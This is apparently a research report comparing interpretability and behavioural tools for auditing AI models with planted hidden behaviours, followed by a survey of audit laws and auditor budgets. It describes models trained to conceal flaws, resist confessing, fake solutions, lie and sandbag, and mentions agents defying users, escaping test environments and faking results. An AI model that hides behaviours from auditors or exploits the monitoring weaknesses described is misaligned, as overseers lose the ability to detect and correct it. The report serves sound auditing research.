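With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used unusual prompts. One had the model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0% success), another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third started the model's reply for it (51.6%). In all three, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and returned every result to the agent. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same methods did no better than ordinary chat.

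The internal tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering (adding a vector to the activations while the model runs) and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activation directly into likely next words. Their average effect depended on how the behaviour was planted.

| Planted with | Training against admissions | Internal tools compared with chat alone | Best behavioural results |
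|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points | 86.6% with raw text completion |
| Documents | Penalty | −3.5 points | 82.6% with raw text completion |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | About the same | Modest gains |
| Demonstrations | Penalty | −3.8 points | No tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points |

The last row is the most worrying for auditors because the internal tools made the agent perform slightly worse on the models that best resisted questioning, where the tools should have been most useful.

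One reason is that the agent often failed to use good evidence. On a model trained to fake solutions to impossible programming problems, the SAE showed latents about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Bad evidence also wasted the agent's time. Steering a model towards honesty made the model admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. A stronger agent than Haiku 4.5 might well handle both kinds of evidence better.

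Results for individual models were more encouraging. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, SAEs in 8 and activation oracles in 14, but two behavioural tools each exposed it in 15. No internal tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. Having that model write users' messages exposed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another, because it kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic.

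The 25,000-token budget counts only what the agent writes. It leaves out the tools' output and the cost of building the tools, including the SAE, which Goodfire had already trained. It also leaves out the second model's prompts, but those need no training run. On cost, the comparison therefore probably favoured the internal tools, and they still did worse. However, Sheshadri and colleagues point to another game, by Taylor and colleagues (2025), in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

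Raw text completion counts as black-box access because it needs no activations, but a developer's public chat service may not offer it. An auditor negotiating for deeper access should ask for full control over the prompt format, which requires no extra compute and helped more here than access to the model's activations.

### Equal numbers of queries

A tool can also look useful only because the behavioural test it competes with was weak. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and put a limit on what an internal tool can add:

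gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I).

Here, I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's answer to a new question, beyond what the auditor already knows from earlier answers and the model's own explanation. If the explanation already reveals the rule the model follows, I is zero even for a perfect tool.

To test this, they trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule, such as whether to buy a car given its price, colour and other facts. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts listed. A third of the models learned to explain their rule correctly, a third learned to give a confident but false explanation based on other facts, and a third learned only to answer. An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten questions, sometimes with one tool's output for the same questions, and had to predict the model's other answers.

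| What the agent had besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE latents | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The margins of error are about two points either way. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as using any internal tool. When it didn't, gradients and relevance patching (a relative of attribution patching) added roughly 3 to 5 points, and dictionaries added nothing.

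Zhong and colleagues also worked out why. For one set of models, they measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores was explained by whether a fact was part of the hidden rule. The share was 56% for relevance patching and 19% for gradients, but at most about 2% for the SAE and logit-lens tools. The SAE and logit-lens scores mostly reflected which fact was being mentioned and gave little sign of what the model would do with it.

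With three questions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when there was no explanation or a false one, and its lead shrank as the number of questions grew. A gradient needs a backward pass, which roughly doubles the computing per question, so a behavioural auditor could have asked about 20 questions with the computing that gradients used for ten. Gradients look like better value when each question is expensive, for instance when it involves hours of agent work, or when the developer limits the number of queries.

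Another reason for caution about those gains is that some of them could apparently come from better reasoning about the same ten answers. A simple program with no internal access, which searched for rules consistent with those answers, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to the gradient methods. However, it had the unfair advantage of knowing what form the rules took. An AI research agent that spent 25.5 hours and about $600 trying 78 improvements gained only another point or two over relevance patching.

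Pando's rules are artificial, its models are small, and the agent couldn't choose its own questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that when methods fail in such a favourable setting, there is reason to doubt they will work in harder ones. That seems right for rules like these, though a model's tendency to deceive may be represented quite differently from a checklist for buying cars.

### Trading access for data and computing

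AuditBench and Pando compare particular tools at a fixed budget. Goyal and colleagues asked how far an auditor could make up for poor access with more data or compute. For each of their three audit tasks, they recorded the probe's score at every combination of access, number of queries and probe size, then drew contour lines through the combinations with equal scores. If a contour runs from high access with little data to low access with plenty of data, the auditor can trade one for the other.

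The first task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Using a bigger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, several times the reduction from access to the hidden layers. With 100 queries and a large probe, an outside auditor could estimate the gap accurately from the outputs alone.

That trade was not possible in the second task, catching a developer who substitutes the response to a different input, because a probe given only the prediction never did better than chance. With deeper access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, but larger probes rarely did. The layers at either end were useful, while the middle one added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer closest to the input retains details that later layers have lost.

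They also point out that faking many layers of activations is harder than changing one answer. This may be the strongest practical argument for internal access, because it holds even if the auditor understands little of what the activations mean. The auditor must still check that the activations are consistent with the input, which takes a capable probe and many samples.

Lie detection fell between the two. Goyal and colleagues used four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters and roughly 450 true-or-false statements for each, with several transcripts per statement. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the system prompt that told the model whether to lie. Averaged over all settings, access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13, nearly all of the gain from looking inside. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by about 0.17 without access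 to hidden layers and by about 0.06 with it.

The probe did slightly better with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer than with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. The experiment's labels were nearly free because the researchers had told the model when to lie. If a person has to label real transcripts at two minutes each and $100 an hour, the additional 2,900 cost about $9,700. Recording one layer of Llama-3.3 70B over 100 transcripts of 2,000 tokens costs about five cents. A developer worried about trade secrets would be more concerned about exposing the model's internals than about the price of computing.

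Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma using only the reply text, and full access added 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. Mistral's was also the only model on which the probe's score kept improving with deeper layers. A rule that gives auditors access to exactly one layer might therefore be about right for Llama but too strict for Mistral.

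Making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by only 0.023 on average, but even the largest probes were tiny. An SAE with 131,072 latents for one layer of Llama-3.3 70B has about 2.1 billion parameters, 70,000 times as many as the largest probes. The experiment didn't test dictionaries, patching or translation into text, so it doesn't show whether those are worth the money. Goyal and colleagues describe their scores as lower bounds, since another method might get more out of the same resources.

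The gains from access also depend on the auditor knowing what kind of lie to look for. The drop from 0.99 to 0.67 on unfamiliar lies was larger for some kinds than others. On Llama, it was smallest (0.18) for a game in which a model claims the opposite of its usual self-description, probably because system prompts sometimes ordered those lies, as they did in the training data. It was largest (0.49) for a model that changes its answer because the user seems to intend harm.

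For the second kind of lie, the probe did best with the reply text and a summary of the word probabilities, and adding hidden layers made it worse. Adding training data beyond about 560 transcripts also lowered scores on unfamiliar lies, typically by 0.015 to 0.028, while larger probes raised them by 0.030 on average. Goyal and colleagues think the hidden layers let the probe specialize in the lies it was trained on. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding has to detect lies the probe wasn't trained on, so the 0.13 gain is probably an overestimate for that auditor.

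### Do planted flaws stand in for natural ones?

Researchers had trained or told every language model in these experiments to behave badly, apart from some of the harmless controls. Real flaws arise gradually from a huge mixture of training data and may leave different traces inside the model.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They trained 61 small models, of about a billion parameters each, to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

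Results from the internal tools still varied widely. Activation oracles revealed the quirk in 41% of tests on average. The rate was 11% with the most realistic method, which blended the quirk into a stage of the model's original training. It averaged 16% when a second model learned the quirk only by imitating the first one's answers, and was as low as 5% to 6% when the first model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Imitation therefore lets researchers make their tests harder with far less computing than repeating a training stage.

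The best results also generally depended on comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which an auditor of a frontier model may not have. SAEs gave so little usable signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

All this suggests that the usual tests are too easy, but Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a bias in the other direction. Planting a flaw often damages the rest of the model. The Pando models they checked scored 86% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality, and their written reasoning no longer looked natural. A model trained to answer only "yes" or "no" could produce nothing when asked to explain a decision. Some of Pando's silent models had therefore lost the ability to describe a rule rather than concealing one, which makes behavioural testing look weaker than it is.

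Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models by a gentler method. The more a model's general knowledge and chat quality recovered, the better the logit lens revealed its rule. In 19 of the *Lottery* models, the logit lens's success also correlated with general knowledge, at 0.76. So damage can also hide a flaw from internal tools, and an auditor can't correct the published detection rates just by lowering them.

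They then built a more lifelike set by training Llama-3.1 8B to have medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor examined 163 of these models with a budget of 15 turns, and each use of an internal tool counted as two turns. This comes closer than AuditBench to accounting for the cost of the tools. All three internal tools helped with the racial bias, but with the age bias, steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

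Behavioural testing worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Looking inside less damaged models revealed more about the racial bias but less about the gender bias. These are correlations, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so they don't establish that damage to the model causes the difference.

The most direct way to avoid this problem is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary user prompts through several models and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out strange responses. An AI agent then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused the behaviour. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's familiar input names, "max" and "min", had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30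 responses when the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

With thousands of such results, they could test the internal tools on natural behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. All three had helped in earlier games with planted flaws, but here none of them made the predictions better than reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to find better ways of using the tools. This result is therefore hard to attribute to a weak auditor, which is the obvious explanation for the AuditBench results.

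The tools picked up relevant concepts but almost never connected them. Among the edits that changed a behaviour, the NLA's output stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. This result covers only tools that read activations, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering, which would come close to running the experiment itself.

Karvonen and colleagues give some reasons not to dismiss these tools. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and a model that is deceiving a grader may represent the deception more clearly. Anthropic also tends to use the tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something, and editing the prompt can't settle that. But they advise treating any causal claim based on these tools as only suggestive. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's published reports on its models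 lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript. Adding that comparison to any audit would cost little.

### What to buy first

Each of those behavioural investigations cost about $1 to $2 in Claude Opus fees, and cheaper models sometimes succeeded for less than a tenth of that.

| Internal evidence | Computing cost | Behavioural investigations for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| One layer's activations for 3,000 transcripts, Llama-3.3 70B | $1.60 | About one |
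| NLA for one layer, Gemma 3 27B | $1,600 | 800 to 1,600 |
| SAE for one layer, Llama-3.3 70B | $2,300 | 1,150 to 2,300 |

The costs in the middle column are calculated from the figures in earlier sections, and the last row includes collecting the activations. In these experiments, the clearest gains from looking inside the model came from inexpensive methods, either a probe on one layer or a gradient. The evidence for dictionaries comes mainly from the 2025 auditing game and a few AuditBench cases, and in those cases behavioural tools did at least as well.

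Access to the weights also allows cheap tests that involve no interpretation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this revealed hidden behaviours without the researchers supplying the situation that normally triggers them. Nobody has yet compared the method with other auditing methods.

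The case for spending more on interpretability is strongest where behavioural tests can't produce the behaviour, for example when a model underperforms on purpose or recognizes a test without saying so. A thousand more test conversations may then find no more than the first hundred did. An auditor can also use the same dictionary for every suspected behaviour, so the SAE in the table costs $23 per behaviour if the auditor checks a hundred. That is a bargain if it raises the chance of finding them, but in AuditBench, SAEs provided little benefit on average for any of the four kinds of model.

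## What do existing and proposed laws ask of auditors?

Illinois is the only American state that requires independent audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. A bill in Congress would go further. The European Union has had rules on evaluating general-purpose models since 2025, and six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. People call most of this work auditing, but little of it clearly requires interpretability.

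Audits differ mainly in whether they check a company or a model. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, a published document on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The evidence is mostly documents, logs and interviews. In a technical examination, the auditor tests the model itself. Probes, dictionaries and patching are directly useful only in this second kind of audit.

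Auditing a company's compliance can overlap with auditing its model. Suppose a framework commits the company to checking each new model's activations for signs of deception. A compliance auditor can use the logs to confirm, without any GPU time, that staff ran the check. To find out whether the result was right, the auditor would have to rerun the check.

| Regime | Coverage | What the examiner checks | How often | Who examines and who pays | Model internals or computing |
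|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Compliance with the safety framework | Yearly from 2028 | Independent auditor, paid by the developer | Neither named |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Same as Illinois | No audit required | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), compliance audit | Over 10²⁶ operations, $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Compliance with the safety framework | Yearly | Independent auditor, paid by the developer | "Systems", but no computing |
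| FRONTIER Act (bill), verification | Over 10²⁶ operations, $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Whether the safeguards are adequate | At least every six months | Federally licensed body, hired by the developer | "Systems", but no computing |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Generally over 10²⁵ operations | The model's risks | Before release and as risks change | The developer and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Both named |
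| White House accord | Six companies | Not specified | No date for finishing | External auditor hired by the company | Neither named |

### Illinois

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes the statute as requiring "an independent audit of compliance" with the Act's section on safety frameworks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describe an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The quoted wording favours the narrower reading, but both readings describe a compliance audit.

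The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The auditor needs experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors may lack the safety expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

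According to Levi and colleagues, auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Krywko reported in September 2026 that the field had no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. If that is still true, the requirement will be hard to apply.

The access clause lets auditors see all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But as the law firms describe it, the clause doesn't mention weights, activations or compute. An auditor who wanted to study activations would have to argue that doing so was necessary to judge compliance, which would be hard unless the developer had committed to such checks in its framework.

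The developer may also forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. A ban on copying would presumably stop the auditor from taking recorded activations away, so any analysis of the model's internals would have to run on the developer's machines. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt their existing protocols for outsiders' access to model weights, so the firm apparently doesn't rule out auditors working near the weights.

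Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. Detailed findings about a model's internals could be among the first things a developer redacts as trade secrets, so regulators might never see them.

### California and New York

Advocates also wanted mandatory audits in California and New York, but neither state's final law requires them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Under both, a large developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess both catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. Latham & Watkins calls this a self-described policy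 commitment. A developer that made little use of outside evaluators could probably comply by accurately describing that limited use.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design and disclose their own practices, while government bodies check their claims. The paper adds that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluators for this to work.

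Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures from 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups on standards for AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of licensing. None of these measures requires a developer to undergo an audit, but standards for auditors would be a natural place to specify how much access and computing a technical examination needs.

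### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is a bipartisan bill that would require two separate reviews. Its yearly compliance audit closely resembles the Illinois one, though the access clause lists "systems" and personnel as well as materials and records. The bill would also require audits of some companies that the Illinois law doesn't cover, such as a developer with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in recent AI spending.

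The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether a company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate, rather than whether the company follows them. Under the bill, they are adequate if they reduce catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweigh it. This applies to both released models and those the company uses only internally.

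The verification section of the FRONTIER Act does not require an IVO to run the model, let alone examine its activations. An IVO could hardly judge whether safeguards work without some testing, but it could rely on the developer's own test results if its licence allowed that. Supporters see verification as testing the product. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by one of the idea's developers, calls it an independent "crash test". The piece was about an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, and the text of the FRONTIER Act supports a weaker description.

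Licensing would therefore determine how technical the reviews become. Each applicant would have to submit a plan listing its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every element adequate. The Under Secretary would also have to set minimum requirements for assessments within 180 days of the law's passage. These could include access to activations or a minimum amount of computing.

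Some provisions would favour deeper technical work. An IVO can lose its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, or if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. If behavioural tests became unreliable because models could detect them, an IVO that used nothing else would risk losing its licence. The IVO must also describe any material limit on its access in its report, and officials can obtain the unredacted version. A developer could still refuse to share activations, but the government would know. But the bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason to pay for expensive checks.

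The bill doesn't guarantee the IVO a minimum time to study a new model. Its shortest deadlines start only when the IVO reaches a conclusion. For example, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use. Reports are due at least every six months. If a developer trained a new base model between reports each time, the IVO would have to rebuild its interpretability tools about twice a year.

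LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had seen no further action by September. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill would override state laws on frontier audits and transparency, and Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the bill passed, the Illinois audits might never begin.

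### The European Union

Only the European rules directly address what an evaluator needs. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, including with adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

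The voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models explains how developers can meet these duties. Its safety chapter commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients where appropriate, and enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It also commits them to computing budgets large enough for long, parallel and repeated runs.

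These terms cover outside evaluators as well as the developer's own teams. A signatory must normally bring in qualified outsiders, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or a proper search finds nobody suitable. But the code doesn't define "adequate" in GPU-hours. A developer could offer only enough compute for a probe on one layer and call that adequate, while an evaluator who wanted a cross-layer transcoder might need thousands of times more.

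### The White House accord

In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

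- By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors will therefore be in place up to a month before the standards they might audit against. The list of deadlines doesn't specify what they should examine or when they should finish. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring either an accounting firm to review its procedures or a technical evaluator to test its models, and the two options would need very different amounts of computing.

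### What compliance might cost

Officials don't appear to have published a cost estimate for any of these audits. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that compliance for one high-risk AI system would cost about €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That estimate covered products such as hiring software, and the draft Act had no rules for general-purpose models at the time. Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's administrative costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but that charge is separate from the auditor's bill.

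A developer that skips its Illinois audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, $1 million would buy about 365,000 GPU-hours. An audit that used more compute than this would cost more than the maximum first fine, though a large developer would presumably also worry about its reputation. The FRONTIER Act has a stronger deterrent, a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues.

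### How training compute decides coverage

All the laws here use the number of operations in a model's training to decide which models they cover. Developers can estimate this number before training starts, and it is a useful proxy for capability, as Epoch AI point out. At the October 2026 rental price and 40% utilization, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $190 million, and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ about $19 million.

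Summaries of New York's law disagree about whether a model must also have cost more than $100 million in computing. Levi and colleagues include this test, whereas Latham & Watkins list only the thresholds that Illinois and California use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) refers to an amended RAISE Act that closely matches the Illinois and California laws, so the $100 million test probably comes from the earlier version.

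The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act count compute from the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. According to Latham & Watkins, the California and New York definitions are materially identical to the Illinois one, so they should work the same way. A model can therefore cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations after its first release. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a base model and added 5 × 10²⁴ for each successive version, the fifth version would be the first to exceed the threshold.

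It is less clear how to count computing spent on other models. Developers often train a model partly on text generated by a larger model. The EU Act's recitals count the computing used to generate this synthetic data towards the total, but the American definitions don't mention it.

The thresholds also don't track how much compute it takes to audit a model. Applying the 6N rule to published token counts gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Llama-3.3 70B, 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 and 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2, excluding fine-tuning. All three, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, are below even the European threshold of 10²⁵. The Commission can designate a model below that threshold if it is as capable as those above it, but the American laws have no obvious equivalent.

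### Anthropic's statement

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Many used considerably fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate the company's training compute (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026) and clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). The models therefore probably fall below the American threshold, even though the laws count training compute broadly.

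This doesn't necessarily exempt Anthropic, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, a covered developer's framework only has to apply to its frontier models. A company could leave out its other models, however capable, and the yearly compliance audit might then not cover them.

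The statement also suggests that the American threshold may miss some of the most capable models, because developers may now be able to advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations. A common worry is the opposite, that compute thresholds will cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI warned that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

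The FRONTIER Act would make that hard to correct, because the Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose a threshold that covers models that present catastrophic risk, but Congress would have to change the law if covering them required a lower threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update thresholds and combine them with other measures. The bill's revenue and AI spending tests don't follow this recommendation, since they apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold.

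The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations would probably still cover many of these Claude models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, would come under the EU rules that mention activations and computing budgets but not under the American audit laws, which apply only above 10²⁶. Regulators would still depend on developers to report the training compute because, as McCandlish's remark suggests, outsiders' estimates can be far off.

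## How much money, computing and time do auditors have?

No American law or bill on frontier audits sets a computing budget, so auditors rely on what donors, governments and developers supply. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, is the best-documented case because it published a detailed account of its investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used roughly $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models over six days. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked in OpenAI's offices.

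Most of the work was reading. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared board. Three people couldn't read all this in six days, so they used AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to search and summarize it. The credits come to about $300 per transcript. At $100 an hour and eight hours a day, the three researchers' time on site would cost only $14,400, though they probably worked longer days and also had to write the report.

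OpenAI at first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million. Assuming an average of 5 million tokens per transcript, one pass over all the transcripts would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last.

The same $400,000 would rent about 146,000 H100-hours, more than three times what Gemma Scope used. But the investigators relied mainly on text, including the agents' written reasoning, so large computing bills are already normal in at least one kind of outside investigation, even without interpretability.

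A vendor's summary of a METR post from October 2026 gives a much higher figure, over $10 million, for a rigorous two-month study. That is about $167,000 a day, compared with $67,000 a day in the Hugging Face investigation. The estimate is secondhand, so it deserves less weight than METR's own figure for work it did.

### Funding

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Less than two years earlier, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) put its share of a $38 million funding package at about $17 million. The new commitments are promises of money that may cover several years, and METR plans to use it for much more than incidents, including studies of what AI systems can do on their own and tests of companies' monitoring systems.

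| Item | Amount | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Hugging Face investigation, 2026 | About $400,000 | Usage, on free credits |
| A rigorous two-month study | Over $10 million | Estimate, secondhand |
| METR's new commitments, 2026 | About $71 million | Funding |
| METR's share of the Audacious package, 2024 | About $17 million | Funding |
| Britain's AI institute, 2023 | £100 million | Initial funding |
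| The American testing centre, 2024 | Up to $10 million | Funding |
| European AI Office tender for safety evaluation, 2025 | About €9 million | Money for outside contractors |

METR could have paid for the $400,000 of Hugging Face credits itself, since they equal about half a percent of its new commitments. Those commitments would cover about seven of the larger studies if METR spent them on nothing else. Demand for investigations may grow faster than its funding. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers defied their users, broke out of test environments or faked results. Spending $400,000 in credits on each would cost nearly $18 million, a quarter of the new commitments. However, METR wants deep investigations only for the worst incidents, and most of the others presumably produced much less material to read.

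The figures for public institutes are older and show what governments initially provided, not what the institutes spend now. Britain began what is now the AI Security Institute with £100 million and promised it priority access to national supercomputers. One of these, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, so a day on the whole machine would provide about 131,000 GPU-hours. Priority access doesn't guarantee a fixed allocation, though, and other researchers also use the machine. The American centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with far less, but even $10 million would rent about 3.6 million H100-hours. With a tenth of that budget, a public body could afford many of the techniques priced so far, but it would still need access to the developer's secret model.

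### The agreements of late 2026

For closed models, auditors need the developer's permission and usually its machines. Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six METR employees with equipment and workspace, and can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

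METR's earlier terms were much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it redacted nothing. An auditor on those terms has almost no use for computing, because there is no model to run.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. One of them, the lab Apollo Research, tests models for deception and sabotage. The project descriptions differ in how much they reveal about computing.

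| Evaluator | Staff and time | What the evaluator can examine | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like access | Anthropic's equipment and internal tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and their written reasoning, internal evaluations, past transcripts | OpenAI |
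| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | As agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals | Goodfire's own analysis platform |

(A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.)

Goodfire's project is the only one in the table that clearly covers model internals, but it is also the least like an audit. According to OpenAI, Goodfire helps monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire will also publish some findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

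METR can sample from checkpoints, meaning it can have them write replies, which doesn't require access to activations. Transluce can use some of its own tools on the models, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Apollo Research argues in a paper listed among its *All Governances Papers* that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access, because models increasingly recognize tests. The access OpenAI lists for Apollo doesn't clearly include white-box access.

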